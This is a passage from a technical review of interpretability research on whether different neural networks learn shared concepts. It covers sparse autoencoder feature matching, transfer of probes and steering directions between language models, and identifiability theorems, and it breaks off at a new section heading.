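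The middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairings. The paired features therefore have related arrangements in the two models, but the distances between them are quite different, much as with the representations of whole inputs in vision and language models.

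Random pairings are a lenient baseline, because a method that matched features only by broad topic would also beat them. Lan and colleagues ran a harder test by shuffling pairs within a topic. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, correct pairs scored 0.83 and shuffled pairs 0.15. For 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the scores were 0.39 and 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

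These scores describe a minority of features. Typically about 20 per cent of feature pairs passed the filters, and only 7 per cent did in a comparison of two Llama models. Each comparison also used two models from the same developer, which probably learned from much the same text. Lan and colleagues conclude that language models are "weakly universal", with similar feature spaces but many features that appear in only one dictionary. The unmatched features could reflect real differences between the models or be artefacts of the sparse autoencoders.

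### The same network twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed differences between models by training two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one model, Pythia 160M. Both autoencoders saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights.

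Because both dictionaries describe the same activation space, researchers can compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired features separately by encoder and by decoder. Each time, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

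By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The threshold is well above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15. But it is not very strict, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

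With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these "orphans" looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activations well, but the feature paired with it in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only that second dictionary would not have known the feature was missing.

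Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. Unmatched features across models are therefore much weaker evidence that the models' concepts differ, because autoencoders trained on the same network can also learn different features. This leaves open whether the network has definite units that the autoencoders miss, or can be divided equally well in many ways.

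### Feature splitting and the size of a dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many features a dictionary contains. A larger dictionary often has several specific features in place of a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to almost all words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, its closest equivalent did not respond to most of the words that new, more specific features covered.

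| Words beginning with | Found by the general "a" feature, 512 features | Found by the general "a" feature, 2,048 features | Found by the specific feature, 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |

The limit on active features explains this. A word like "above" begins with both "a" and "ab". Representing those properties separately takes two active features, but one feature that mixes their directions can represent both. The specific "ab" feature was such a mixture, roughly 0.85 times an "ab" direction plus 0.36 times an "a" direction. When it is active, the general "a" feature adds little and often does not activate. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case, in which a feature for words starting with "L" may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

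The label "begins with a" for the general feature would therefore be wrong for three-quarters of the "ab" words. It would still look right on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, because the feature does not activate on the exceptions.

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders are not canonical units, because they change with the size of the dictionary. The training objective does not determine a correct size, since extra features can nearly always improve the reconstruction. A concept of dogs might be one feature in a small dictionary and a collection of breeds, postures and dog-related phrases in a large one. This is a clear case of Wentworth's complaint that researchers choose the network's ontology for it. Dictionary size also limits what matching can show. If someone pairs a dictionary of 4,096 features one-to-one with one of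 131,072, more than 96 per cent of the features in the larger one must go unmatched, even if both describe the same network.

### Shared regions with different axes

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different random seed. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and nearly 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

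When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, removing stable ones harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This is an average effect, however, and an unstable feature was active on only about 0.2 per cent of tokens, so it could matter greatly in a rare situation and barely affect the average. Unstable features were also more superficial. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases.

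Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, they occupied similar regions of activation space in every run. For example, earlier researchers found the months of the year arranged in a circle in several language models. The circle lies in a plane, and a dictionary needs only three features to cover that plane. If one run places features at January, May and September, and another places them at March, July and November, both cover the same plane. But the nearest features from different runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so the matching test would find no matches between the runs.

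Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features each had their own direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar regions.

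The evidence for shared regions in GPT-2 itself is less clear. The unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and a region that large would overlap heavily with almost any other. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run and was almost as accurate in other runs, so the regions have something in common beyond their size. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

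### More training data

Autoencoders might also learn different features because they were trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose.

For one common type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million training tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the 500-million-token level with far less data. A dictionary can reproduce a network's activations well even if most of its features differ from those of a dictionary trained on more data. In one pair of moderately similar features, the one learned from less data responded to words about cancer and other medical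 topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Even 29 per cent may overstate how much independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights, which would have given many features a common starting point.

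Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it will converge, given enough data, under certain conditions, including that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. More data improves the estimate of how good each dictionary is, but it doesn't break ties between equally good dictionaries, such as those for the circle of months. Working with GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell early in training and levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens.

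### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models together instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. In a crosscoder, each feature has a separate direction in each model. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. A universal sparse autoencoder computes the active features for a batch of inputs from one randomly chosen model's activations, and it is trained to reconstruct every model's activations from those features.

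Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended this approach to four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first line up stretches of tokens that spell out the same text. Each model m then produces a list of feature activations aₘ, and the method selects the k features with the highest total in

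a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

Dividing by the length ‖aₘ‖ stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the selection. Half the time during training, the selection depends on a single randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The training objective rewards reconstructing each model's activations from themselves and from those of the other three models.

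When each model selected features alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3 per cent of the variance in activations on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. A universal sparse autoencoder trained on the same models explained 76.0 per cent, and a crosscoder explained 57.4 per cent. Activations of the same feature in different models were 1.8 times as strongly correlated as those of features that Ognev and colleagues trained separately and then paired.

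Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards the models for using the same features. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this problem for scores measured under joint selection, so their tests with each model working alone are more informative. The small loss in reconstruction is also informative, because training could not have forced arbitrary concepts to correspond when each model reaches the dictionary through only a linear map and a cut-off at zero. Features computed from one model also reconstructed another model's activations better than the best direct linear map between the two models did.

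The experiment therefore shows that one set of features can describe all four models fairly well, but not that each model's own best description would contain those features. The method is also not well suited to finding concepts that only one model has, because the objective discourages separate features for them. Crosscoders have less pressure towards agreement, and researchers already use them to look for differences between models.

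### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation of why dictionaries vary. They suppose that a network's representation of an input x is a sum of atomic features,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is a direction, M may be very large, and at most K of the activations z are above zero for any input. If the inputs include enough combinations of atoms, they prove that these atoms are unique in a strong sense. Any other dictionary that describes every input exactly with no more than K features at a time must be at least as large. A smaller one would sometimes need at least 2K.

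In their informal example, someone describes the view from a window, which always includes a tree beside a pavement. A single word for "pavement-tree" saves space until the person sees a tree in a field. They then have to say "pavement-tree without the pavement", which is longer than a single word for "tree". As the range of scenes grows, separate words for trees and pavements become more efficient. The argument resembles the one behind condensation, in which the most efficient way of organising data also determines its concepts.

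Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary smaller than M, which cannot contain every atom, still recovers the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A good dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C is a constant. If the shares fall off as 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about √(m/C) atoms. With C = 1, a dictionary of 16,384 is guaranteed to recover only about 128 atoms. Simulations recovered many more, so autoencoders can probably do better than the proof guarantees.

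On this theory, dictionaries of different sizes should share their most common features. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, the median share was 1 per cent.

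The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return once a dictionary is large enough to hold both the general and the specific ones. The feature for words beginning with "a" did return in the largest dictionaries. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries activate as many features at once as the largest did. Splitting may therefore result mostly from too tight a limit on active features. This weakens the argument that dictionaries have no natural size, although researchers still have to choose the limit.

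However, the theory assumes that no small group of atoms can cancel out, which excludes the cases that cause the most trouble. Any three directions in a plane can cancel out if negative weights are allowed, so the theory does not apply to twelve months in a plane or to the artificial features that autoencoders failed to recover consistently. The experiments support the idea that a network has many definite units, but they compare dictionaries of the same network, so they do not test whether another network has the same units.

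### Separating the tool from the models

To measure how much the features of two language models differ, researchers need to know how often their method matches features between two dictionaries of the same network. Suppose it matches 40 per cent of features in that case, and 30 per cent between dictionaries of two different networks. The networks then seem to share about three-quarters of the features the method can match, rather than 30 per cent. Both figures must come from the same matching rule. Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent is based on cosines between feature directions, which work only within one activation space, so it cannot serve as the ceiling for pairs that Lan and colleagues matched by activation.

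Lan and colleagues ran their method on dictionaries that differed only in random seed. For Pythia-70m, the average SVCCA score between matching layers was 0.376, while a dictionary compared with itself scores 1. For a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the score was as high as 0.94. The Pythia dictionaries had seen only 100 million tokens, about 1 per cent as many as those in the main experiments, so neither figure is a reliable upper limit for the main results. But these scores differ so much that a score of 0.3 between two Llama models is hard to interpret without a same-model comparison.

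The opposite error is to attribute agreement to the models when the method created it. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped another group match features between adjacent layers. The shared seed could also make a Gemma model and its fine-tuned version look more similar than they are. It should matter less for models of different widths, because their feature directions have different numbers of coordinates.

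A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so it can serve as a check against false agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across seeds collapsed, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that a network has learned a feature than a convincing description is. Lan and colleagues also found almost no similarity between a trained Pythia-70m and a randomised one. That result is weaker than it sounds, because only 1 per cent of pairs passed their filters, and comparisons using similarly trained autoencoders on normal models kept only 2 to 4 per cent.

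Comparing different types of autoencoder on the same network shows how much instability comes from the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features.

| Type of autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
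| TopK, with a fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The network is the same in every row, so the differences come from the autoencoders. The most stable type also reconstructs the activations least accurately, and it could be making the same mistakes in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several TopK runs, keeping those that recurred most often, and briefly retraining the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable features.

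None of these studies combines all the necessary comparisons. A decisive experiment would train several networks from different seeds and several autoencoders on each, then apply one matching rule throughout. If features matched as often between networks as between autoencoders trained on the same network, the remaining disagreement would come from the autoencoders or from regions with no preferred axes. The evidence so far suggests that networks contain many units that a careful researcher can find repeatedly, along with regions that dictionaries divide differently each time. Someone who wants to use a concept to set a goal would have to check which of these it falls into, because a concept spread over several unstable features can't be specified by pointing to one of them. They can also avoid dictionaries by finding a direction that changes one model's behaviour and testing whether it has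 the same effect in another.

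## Moving concepts from one model to another

If two models share a concept, a researcher should be able to find it in one and use it in the other. Suppose a direction in one network's activations represents "dog". The researcher can translate that direction into a second network's activation space and check whether it still picks out texts about dogs, or still makes the network write about them. This is a harder test than a similarity score, because two models can score well without anyone knowing which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. Successful transfer would also let people find a concept once in a well-studied network and reuse it in newer ones.

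### Fitting a map

The usual method needs paired activations. A researcher runs the same texts through networks A and B, records the activations h_A(x) and h_B(x) for each text x, and finds the matrix M and offset b that minimise

Σₓ ‖h_B(x) − M·h_A(x) − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is ordinary linear regression. The second penalizes large entries in M, which makes the map less likely to fit noise.

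In this invented example, each network has only two dimensions and reads short descriptions of an animal in a landscape.

| Description | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog on grass | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sheep on snow | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Dog on snow | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

In network A, the first coordinate is the animal and the second is the landscape. Without the penalty, fitting the first three rows gives a map that sends (a, s) to (a + s, s), with no offset. The map correctly predicts (2, 1) for the dog on snow, a row that was not used in the fitting.

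To steer network A from "sheep" to "dog", the researcher adds (1, 0). The map sends this step to (1, 0) in network B, where it also turns either sheep into the corresponding dog. The offset cancels because a step is the difference between two activations.

Probes transfer by a different rule from steering directions. In network A, a probe for dogs reads the first coordinate. In network B, the first coordinate is 1 both for a dog on grass and for a sheep on snow, so the probe must subtract the second coordinate from the first. Its weights are (1, −1), while the steering direction is (1, 0). In general, steering directions transfer by the forward map M, δ_B = M·δ_A, and probes transfer by the transpose of the map N from B back to A, w_B = Nᵀ·w_A. The two rules always give the same direction only if the map is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

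A linear map between large networks has enough free parameters to fit coincidences. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 texts, regression without a penalty could match even randomly paired activations perfectly. To guard against this, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) allows only a rotation, fits it on one set of concepts, and tests it on others that share no word stems with the first set. It then compares the mapped vectors with the receiving model's own vectors, with random directions, and with the results of a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

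### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, uses no paired texts.

The shape of a cloud of points can be enough to match one model's vectors to another's. Suppose one model's vectors form three clusters at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and another model's vectors form the same triangle, rotated. The first triangle fits over the second in only one way, which shows which clusters correspond. If the triangle had equal sides, it would fit in six ways, five of which would pair clusters wrongly. The method therefore depends on both models producing clouds of the same irregular shape.

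In vec2vec, small networks convert each model's vectors into a common space and back out again. Training pushes them in several directions at once. A classifier learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make that impossible. Cycle consistency requires that a vector translated from A to B and back should return to where it started:

‖F_BA(F_AB(x)) − x‖² ≈ 0

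The cycle condition alone cannot identify the right translation. A wrong rotation of the equal-sided triangle can be undone exactly, so it passes. Jha and colleagues also penalise changes in the inner products between pairs of vectors, which preserves the shape of the cloud. On one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when they dropped either the cycle condition or the inner-product condition.

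The main tests covered five text-embedding models with 109 to 278 million parameters, built on three pretrained networks, or backbones. The translators learned from a million short passages for each model, taken from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and the two models' sets had no passages in common. Jha and colleagues then translated each new text's vector and checked whether the closest vector in the target space belonged to the same text. The results below are for models with different backbones, including CLIP, which also learned from images.

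| Test | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Translation into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Translation out of CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence that these models arrange ordinary English text in closely related ways. A standard matching method matched almost none correctly, even though it had the advantage of vectors for the same texts from both models. The three models with a BERT backbone should be considered separately, because their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation.

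Cosine similarity, the study's other measure, is much less informative. From GTR to E5, vec2vec and the matching method both scored 0.83, but vec2vec ranked the correct text first 84 per cent of the time and the matching method never did. A translation can evidently be close to the correct embedding without preserving what distinguishes one text from another.

Training was also unreliable. In a test with a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 random starts succeeded for models with different backbones, compared with 14 of 15 for models that shared one. The main results come from the best of several starts, and someone without paired data would need another way to recognise a good one. With 10,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million, accuracy on one pair of models fell to 1 per cent, but with 50,000 it was 81 per cent.

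Another experiment comes closer to moving a named concept between models. Jha and colleagues embedded the names of topics or diseases with the target model and checked which names lay closest to each text's translated vector. For tweets, this worked about as well as using one model throughout. For medical records, at least one of the ten closest disease descriptions was correct for only 9 to 36 per cent of records when the models had different backbones, compared with 76 to 100 per cent within a single model. The translator had seen very few of these diseases in training, so it is impressive that translated vectors did better than untranslated ones for most pairs of models. But most of the information about specific diseases was lost, and a goal might well depend on a concept that is just as specialised.

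Image retrieval gave a similar result. When the researchers translated a text-only model's caption vectors into CLIP's space, the matching photograph was among the 16 closest of 5,000 for 23 per cent of captions. The rate would be 0.3 per cent by chance, and it was 75 per cent with CLIP's own caption vectors.

### Probes and steering directions

An embedding model only outputs a vector, but a language model's activations affect the text it generates, so researchers can test whether a translated concept still changes behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both probes and steering directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They did this for truthfulness, using true and false answers to trick questions, and for sentiment, using positive and negative reviews.

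Each ordered pair of models had its own linear map, fitted on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts. The fitting used none of the labelled examples, so a direction could work in the target model only if both models encoded the concept along directions that the map had already matched.

For steering, they used the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for examples with and without the concept. For probing, they adjusted it for how much the activations vary within each group:

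w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, which disappears as λ grows. The adjustment does what subtracting the landscape did in the two-dimensional example. Because of it, a direction that works well as a probe can steer badly. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to change predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

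Probe transfer was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. A probe no better than chance scores 0.5. If the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried probe scores 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85 per cent, of the target probe's performance above chance. Across the 12 combinations of concept and model pair, carried probes kept 81 to 91 per cent. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own direction, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

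These figures overstate the contrast between probing and steering. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without that ceiling, transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their performance and beat steering in 9 cases. Of the 12 cases, 9 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts (R² between 0.13 and 0.47) than on neutral text (0.48 to 0.70), so some of the lost steering effect may come from errors in the maps rather than differences between the models.

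As a control, Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes and steering directions by the wrong rule, and found that each transferred well only by its own. They also transferred a direction for "unknown", which makes a model more likely to say that it doesn't know. On questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, the transferred direction kept 30 to 79 per cent of the native direction's effect. The low end may mean very little, because in Qwen a random direction with the same side effect raised the share of "don't know" answers by 9 percentage points, compared with 30 for the native direction.

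Other studies also found partial transfer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that change the language of a reply from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. For some languages the transferred direction worked about as well as the large model's own, while for others it hardly worked, with few cases in between. An average across languages would hide this split, which shows that a map that transfers one concept may not transfer another.

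*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map using the unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activations to score each possible next token. This did not require running any text through the models. In most cases, the carried steering directions had effects similar to those of the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used a small model to steer a larger one, but its formula adds the map's offset to every carried direction. The offset should cancel, so adding it introduces a constant shift unrelated to the concept. Random directions sent through the same formula would be a necessary control.

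Linear maps fitted on ordinary text carry some concepts from one model to another well enough to change what the second model does. This is better evidence for shared concepts than any similarity score. However, all of these language models learned from human text, and people write about these concepts constantly.

### When equal outputs guarantee a linear map

There is a mathematical reason to expect linear maps to work, at least at the end of a network. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two models of a common type give exactly the same output probabilities, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

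Let f(x) be the final activations for an input x, and let g(y) be the vector for a possible output y, such as the next token. Both have d dimensions. The model's probabilities are

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Most language models and image classifiers end this way. Dividing the probability of y by that of a fixed reference output y₀ removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

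log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so the right-hand sides are equal too. Choose d outputs and stack their difference vectors, g(y) − g(y₀), as the rows of a square matrix G, with G′ for the second model. Then G·f(x) = G′·f′(x) for every input. If both matrices are invertible,

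f(x) = G⁻¹G′ · f′(x)

For models with two dimensions and three outputs, say "dog", "sheep" and "wolf", the shared quantities are the log odds of dog against wolf and of sheep against wolf. Each model's two coordinates are a linear transformation of those two numbers.

The matrices are invertible only if there are at least d + 1 possible outputs whose vectors point in enough different directions. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions does not. The proof also assumes that the two models have the same number of dimensions and agree exactly on every input.

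Real models only approximate these conditions, but Roeder and colleagues found the pattern the theorem suggests. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 using a measure that allows for any linear map. The final layers matched much better than three earlier layers. In image models, the match improved with more training data and wider networks.

Unlike the natural latent theorem, this result covers how a network encodes its information as well as what information it has, but only at the final layer, where the activations are little more than a recoding of the output probabilities. A concept that a network uses halfway through a computation, such as an intermediate goal in a plan, may not be separately represented there. This result also allows the map to stretch some directions and shrink others, so two models that satisfy it perfectly can still have different nearest neighbours.

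### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem assumes exactly equal outputs, which no two separately trained networks have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not imply nearly equivalent representations. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's.

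In their counterexample, one model's final activations form one cluster for each output. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, with the output vectors rearranged to match. Both models give the right answer, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation after the best linear fit stayed at about 0.001.

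This happens because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs, even though they help determine the geometry. Suppose one model gives "truck" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion. This difference adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but it changes the log odds by 6.9, and the log odds determine the activations in the identifiability proof.

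Nielsen and colleagues found similar rearrangements in image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers. In one training run, the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two classifiers performed almost equally well, yet the correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is large, so this is an example of models with nearly equal performance but not nearly equal outputs. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also forces the clusters into an arbitrary order, which a wider layer might avoid.

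They then defined a stricter distance that compares log probabilities, so that unlikely outputs count. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the mismatch between their representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), which is about 0.0001 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Even their CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose representations had only two dimensions, were too far apart for the bound to apply. On artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

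Two networks can therefore both predict well without sharing a geometry. When translation between real models succeeds, something besides good predictions must contribute, such as similar training data, a shared bias towards certain solutions, or the structure of the world. The proof doesn't settle whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, but it shows that we can't infer that two models have the same concepts just because they predict equally well.

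### Similar inputs and different reasoning

Two models might also encode a problem similarly but then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Their main measure was CKA, which scores how well the pairwise similarities between problems in one model match those in another.

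Usama and Chang divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern was reversed. Pairs that gave different answers had more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer. They conclude that the models share a way of encoding inputs but not a way of reasoning.

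The fall in late layers is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Rotations and uniform changes of scale don't affect CKA, but other linear maps can, so two final layers that are equivalent by Roeder and colleagues' theorem can still get a low score. In the GPT-2 comparison, which allowed for any linear map, the last layers matched best. Those models came from one family and used the same tokens, whereas Usama and Chang's models have different vocabularies, which also makes their final layers harder to compare.

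Their baseline is more damaging to claims of convergence. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained networks had only 0.612, so the trained networks' score is not evidence that they share concepts. CKA scores are inflated when wide networks are tested on few inputs, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because untrained networks also had the higher neighbour score. They shared 59 per cent of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44 per cent for trained networks and less than 1 per cent expected by chance. Random weights probably preserve some similarities between inputs, such as length and repeated words, and training replaces some of these with distinctions that differ between models.

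The baseline score of 0.612 is difficult to reconcile with the scores above 0.8 for both hard and easy problems. Sample size may explain some of the difference, since the baseline used all 800 problems and the hard and easy groups had just over 200 each. By the rough formula for pure noise, d/(n + d), activations spread evenly over 1,260 dimensions would score 0.61 on 800 problems and about 0.86 on 200. Real activations are not noise, but the effect of sample size makes the absolute scores difficult to interpret without the shuffling correction that Gröger and colleagues introduced.

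Training could give two networks the same useful features while making their overall geometries less alike, so a lower CKA after training does not show that learning makes their concepts less similar. Gerasimov and colleagues' test on GPT-2 found the opposite, with features recurring far more often in the trained network than in a random one.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions from a model's activations changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of its answers, depending on which problems they included. They describe the shared information as "epiphenomenal", meaning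 present but with little effect. This finding may not extend to other variables. A probe for correctness may mostly detect how hard a question looks, which has no obvious use in choosing between answers.

### Swapping variables between networks

Causal methods compare networks by how they use their activations. Model Alignment Search, which Satchel Grant introduced in 2025, learns a rotation for each of two networks so that a few of the rotated coordinates hold the same behaviourally relevant information in both. It tests this by copying those coordinates from one network into the other, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the second network behaves as if it had the first one's information.

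Suppose two networks each read a row of symbols and then print the same number of dots. Network A has read seven symbols and network B has read three. A researcher rotates both sets of activations, replaces B's shared coordinates with A's, rotates the result back, and lets B continue. If B prints seven dots, the copied coordinates contain the count in a form that B can use. If B still prints three, it is not using the shared coordinates, even if a probe can read the count from them in both networks.

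A swap gives us an exact prediction for each pair of inputs, whereas with steering it is often hard to say how large the change in behaviour should be. A swap can also show that two networks use the same variable despite having low CKA, which can happen when the variable takes up only a small part of their activations.

Because training rewards rotations that make the swaps work, researchers have to test the rotations on new inputs. They also have to limit the kind of map they allow, since a flexible enough map could calculate the count itself and pass the result to B. A rotation cannot do that, but it can miss a variable that one of the networks encodes along a curve.

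The largest obstacle for alignment is that researchers have to know what the second network should do after the swap. This is obvious for a count, but for a concept such as what the user wants, they would need many pairs of situations in which they agree on what the user wants and on how a network with this information would act.

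## Do machine concepts match human ones?

Researchers could copy a variable from one network into another, see the second network use it correctly, and still not know what the variable stands for. Such a transfer would not help someone choosing a goal for an AI system, because they need to know what the target concept covers and be able to judge, in unfamiliar situations, whether the system is applying it as they meant.

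*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have and what only machines have. An alignment target has to be a shared concept, because a network has no representation of a concept that only people have, and people can't tell whether a concept that only the network has would make a good goal. The human-compatibility part of the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that people and machines share many concepts, which researchers can test by comparing models with people.

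### Which object is the odd one out?

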